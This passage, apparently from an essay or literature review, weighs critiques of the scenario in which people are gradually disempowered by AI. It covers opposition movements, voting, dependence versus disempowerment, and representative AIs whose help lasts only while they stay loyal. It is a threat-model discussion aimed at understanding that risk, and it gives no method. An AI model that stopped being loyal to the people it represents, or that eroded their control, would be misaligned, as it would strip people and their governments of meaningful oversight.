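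Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history. Their feedback loops only make things worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on their expectations, as when customers who fear a bank's collapse withdraw their money. Expectations about AI could likewise produce political movements and conflict well before the technology makes human labour unnecessary.

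Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken resistance. This is plausible, but it does not show that companies would win. Jedlička is right that opposition could change the outcome, though it could also come too late or fail. Neither work estimates how strong the opposition would be.

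Other critics stress the controls that people would still have. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposal for AI-run companies, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This reply is incomplete, because a vote has an effect only if officials carry out the result, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would still have reasons to do so. A better reply is that governments already serve many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners. But pensioners live among workers who care about them and expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's labour was needed.

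*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country could therefore let AI run its tax system and still be in control, as long as its parliament could change the AI's instructions and have them obeyed. That control would be hard to maintain if nobody remembered how to collect taxes without the AI.

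The change may also begin before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams do better work but defer to AI on questions of value, people could still appear to make economically important decisions that no longer reflect what people want.

A comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* discusses what would happen if everyone had a loyal AI to represent them. These AIs could bargain, watch officials and organise voters, so people might keep considerable influence even if nobody needed their work. But nearly all of that influence would be borrowed, and would last only as long as the AIs stayed loyal, companies kept them running, and courts and governments kept recognising the claims they made in people's names.
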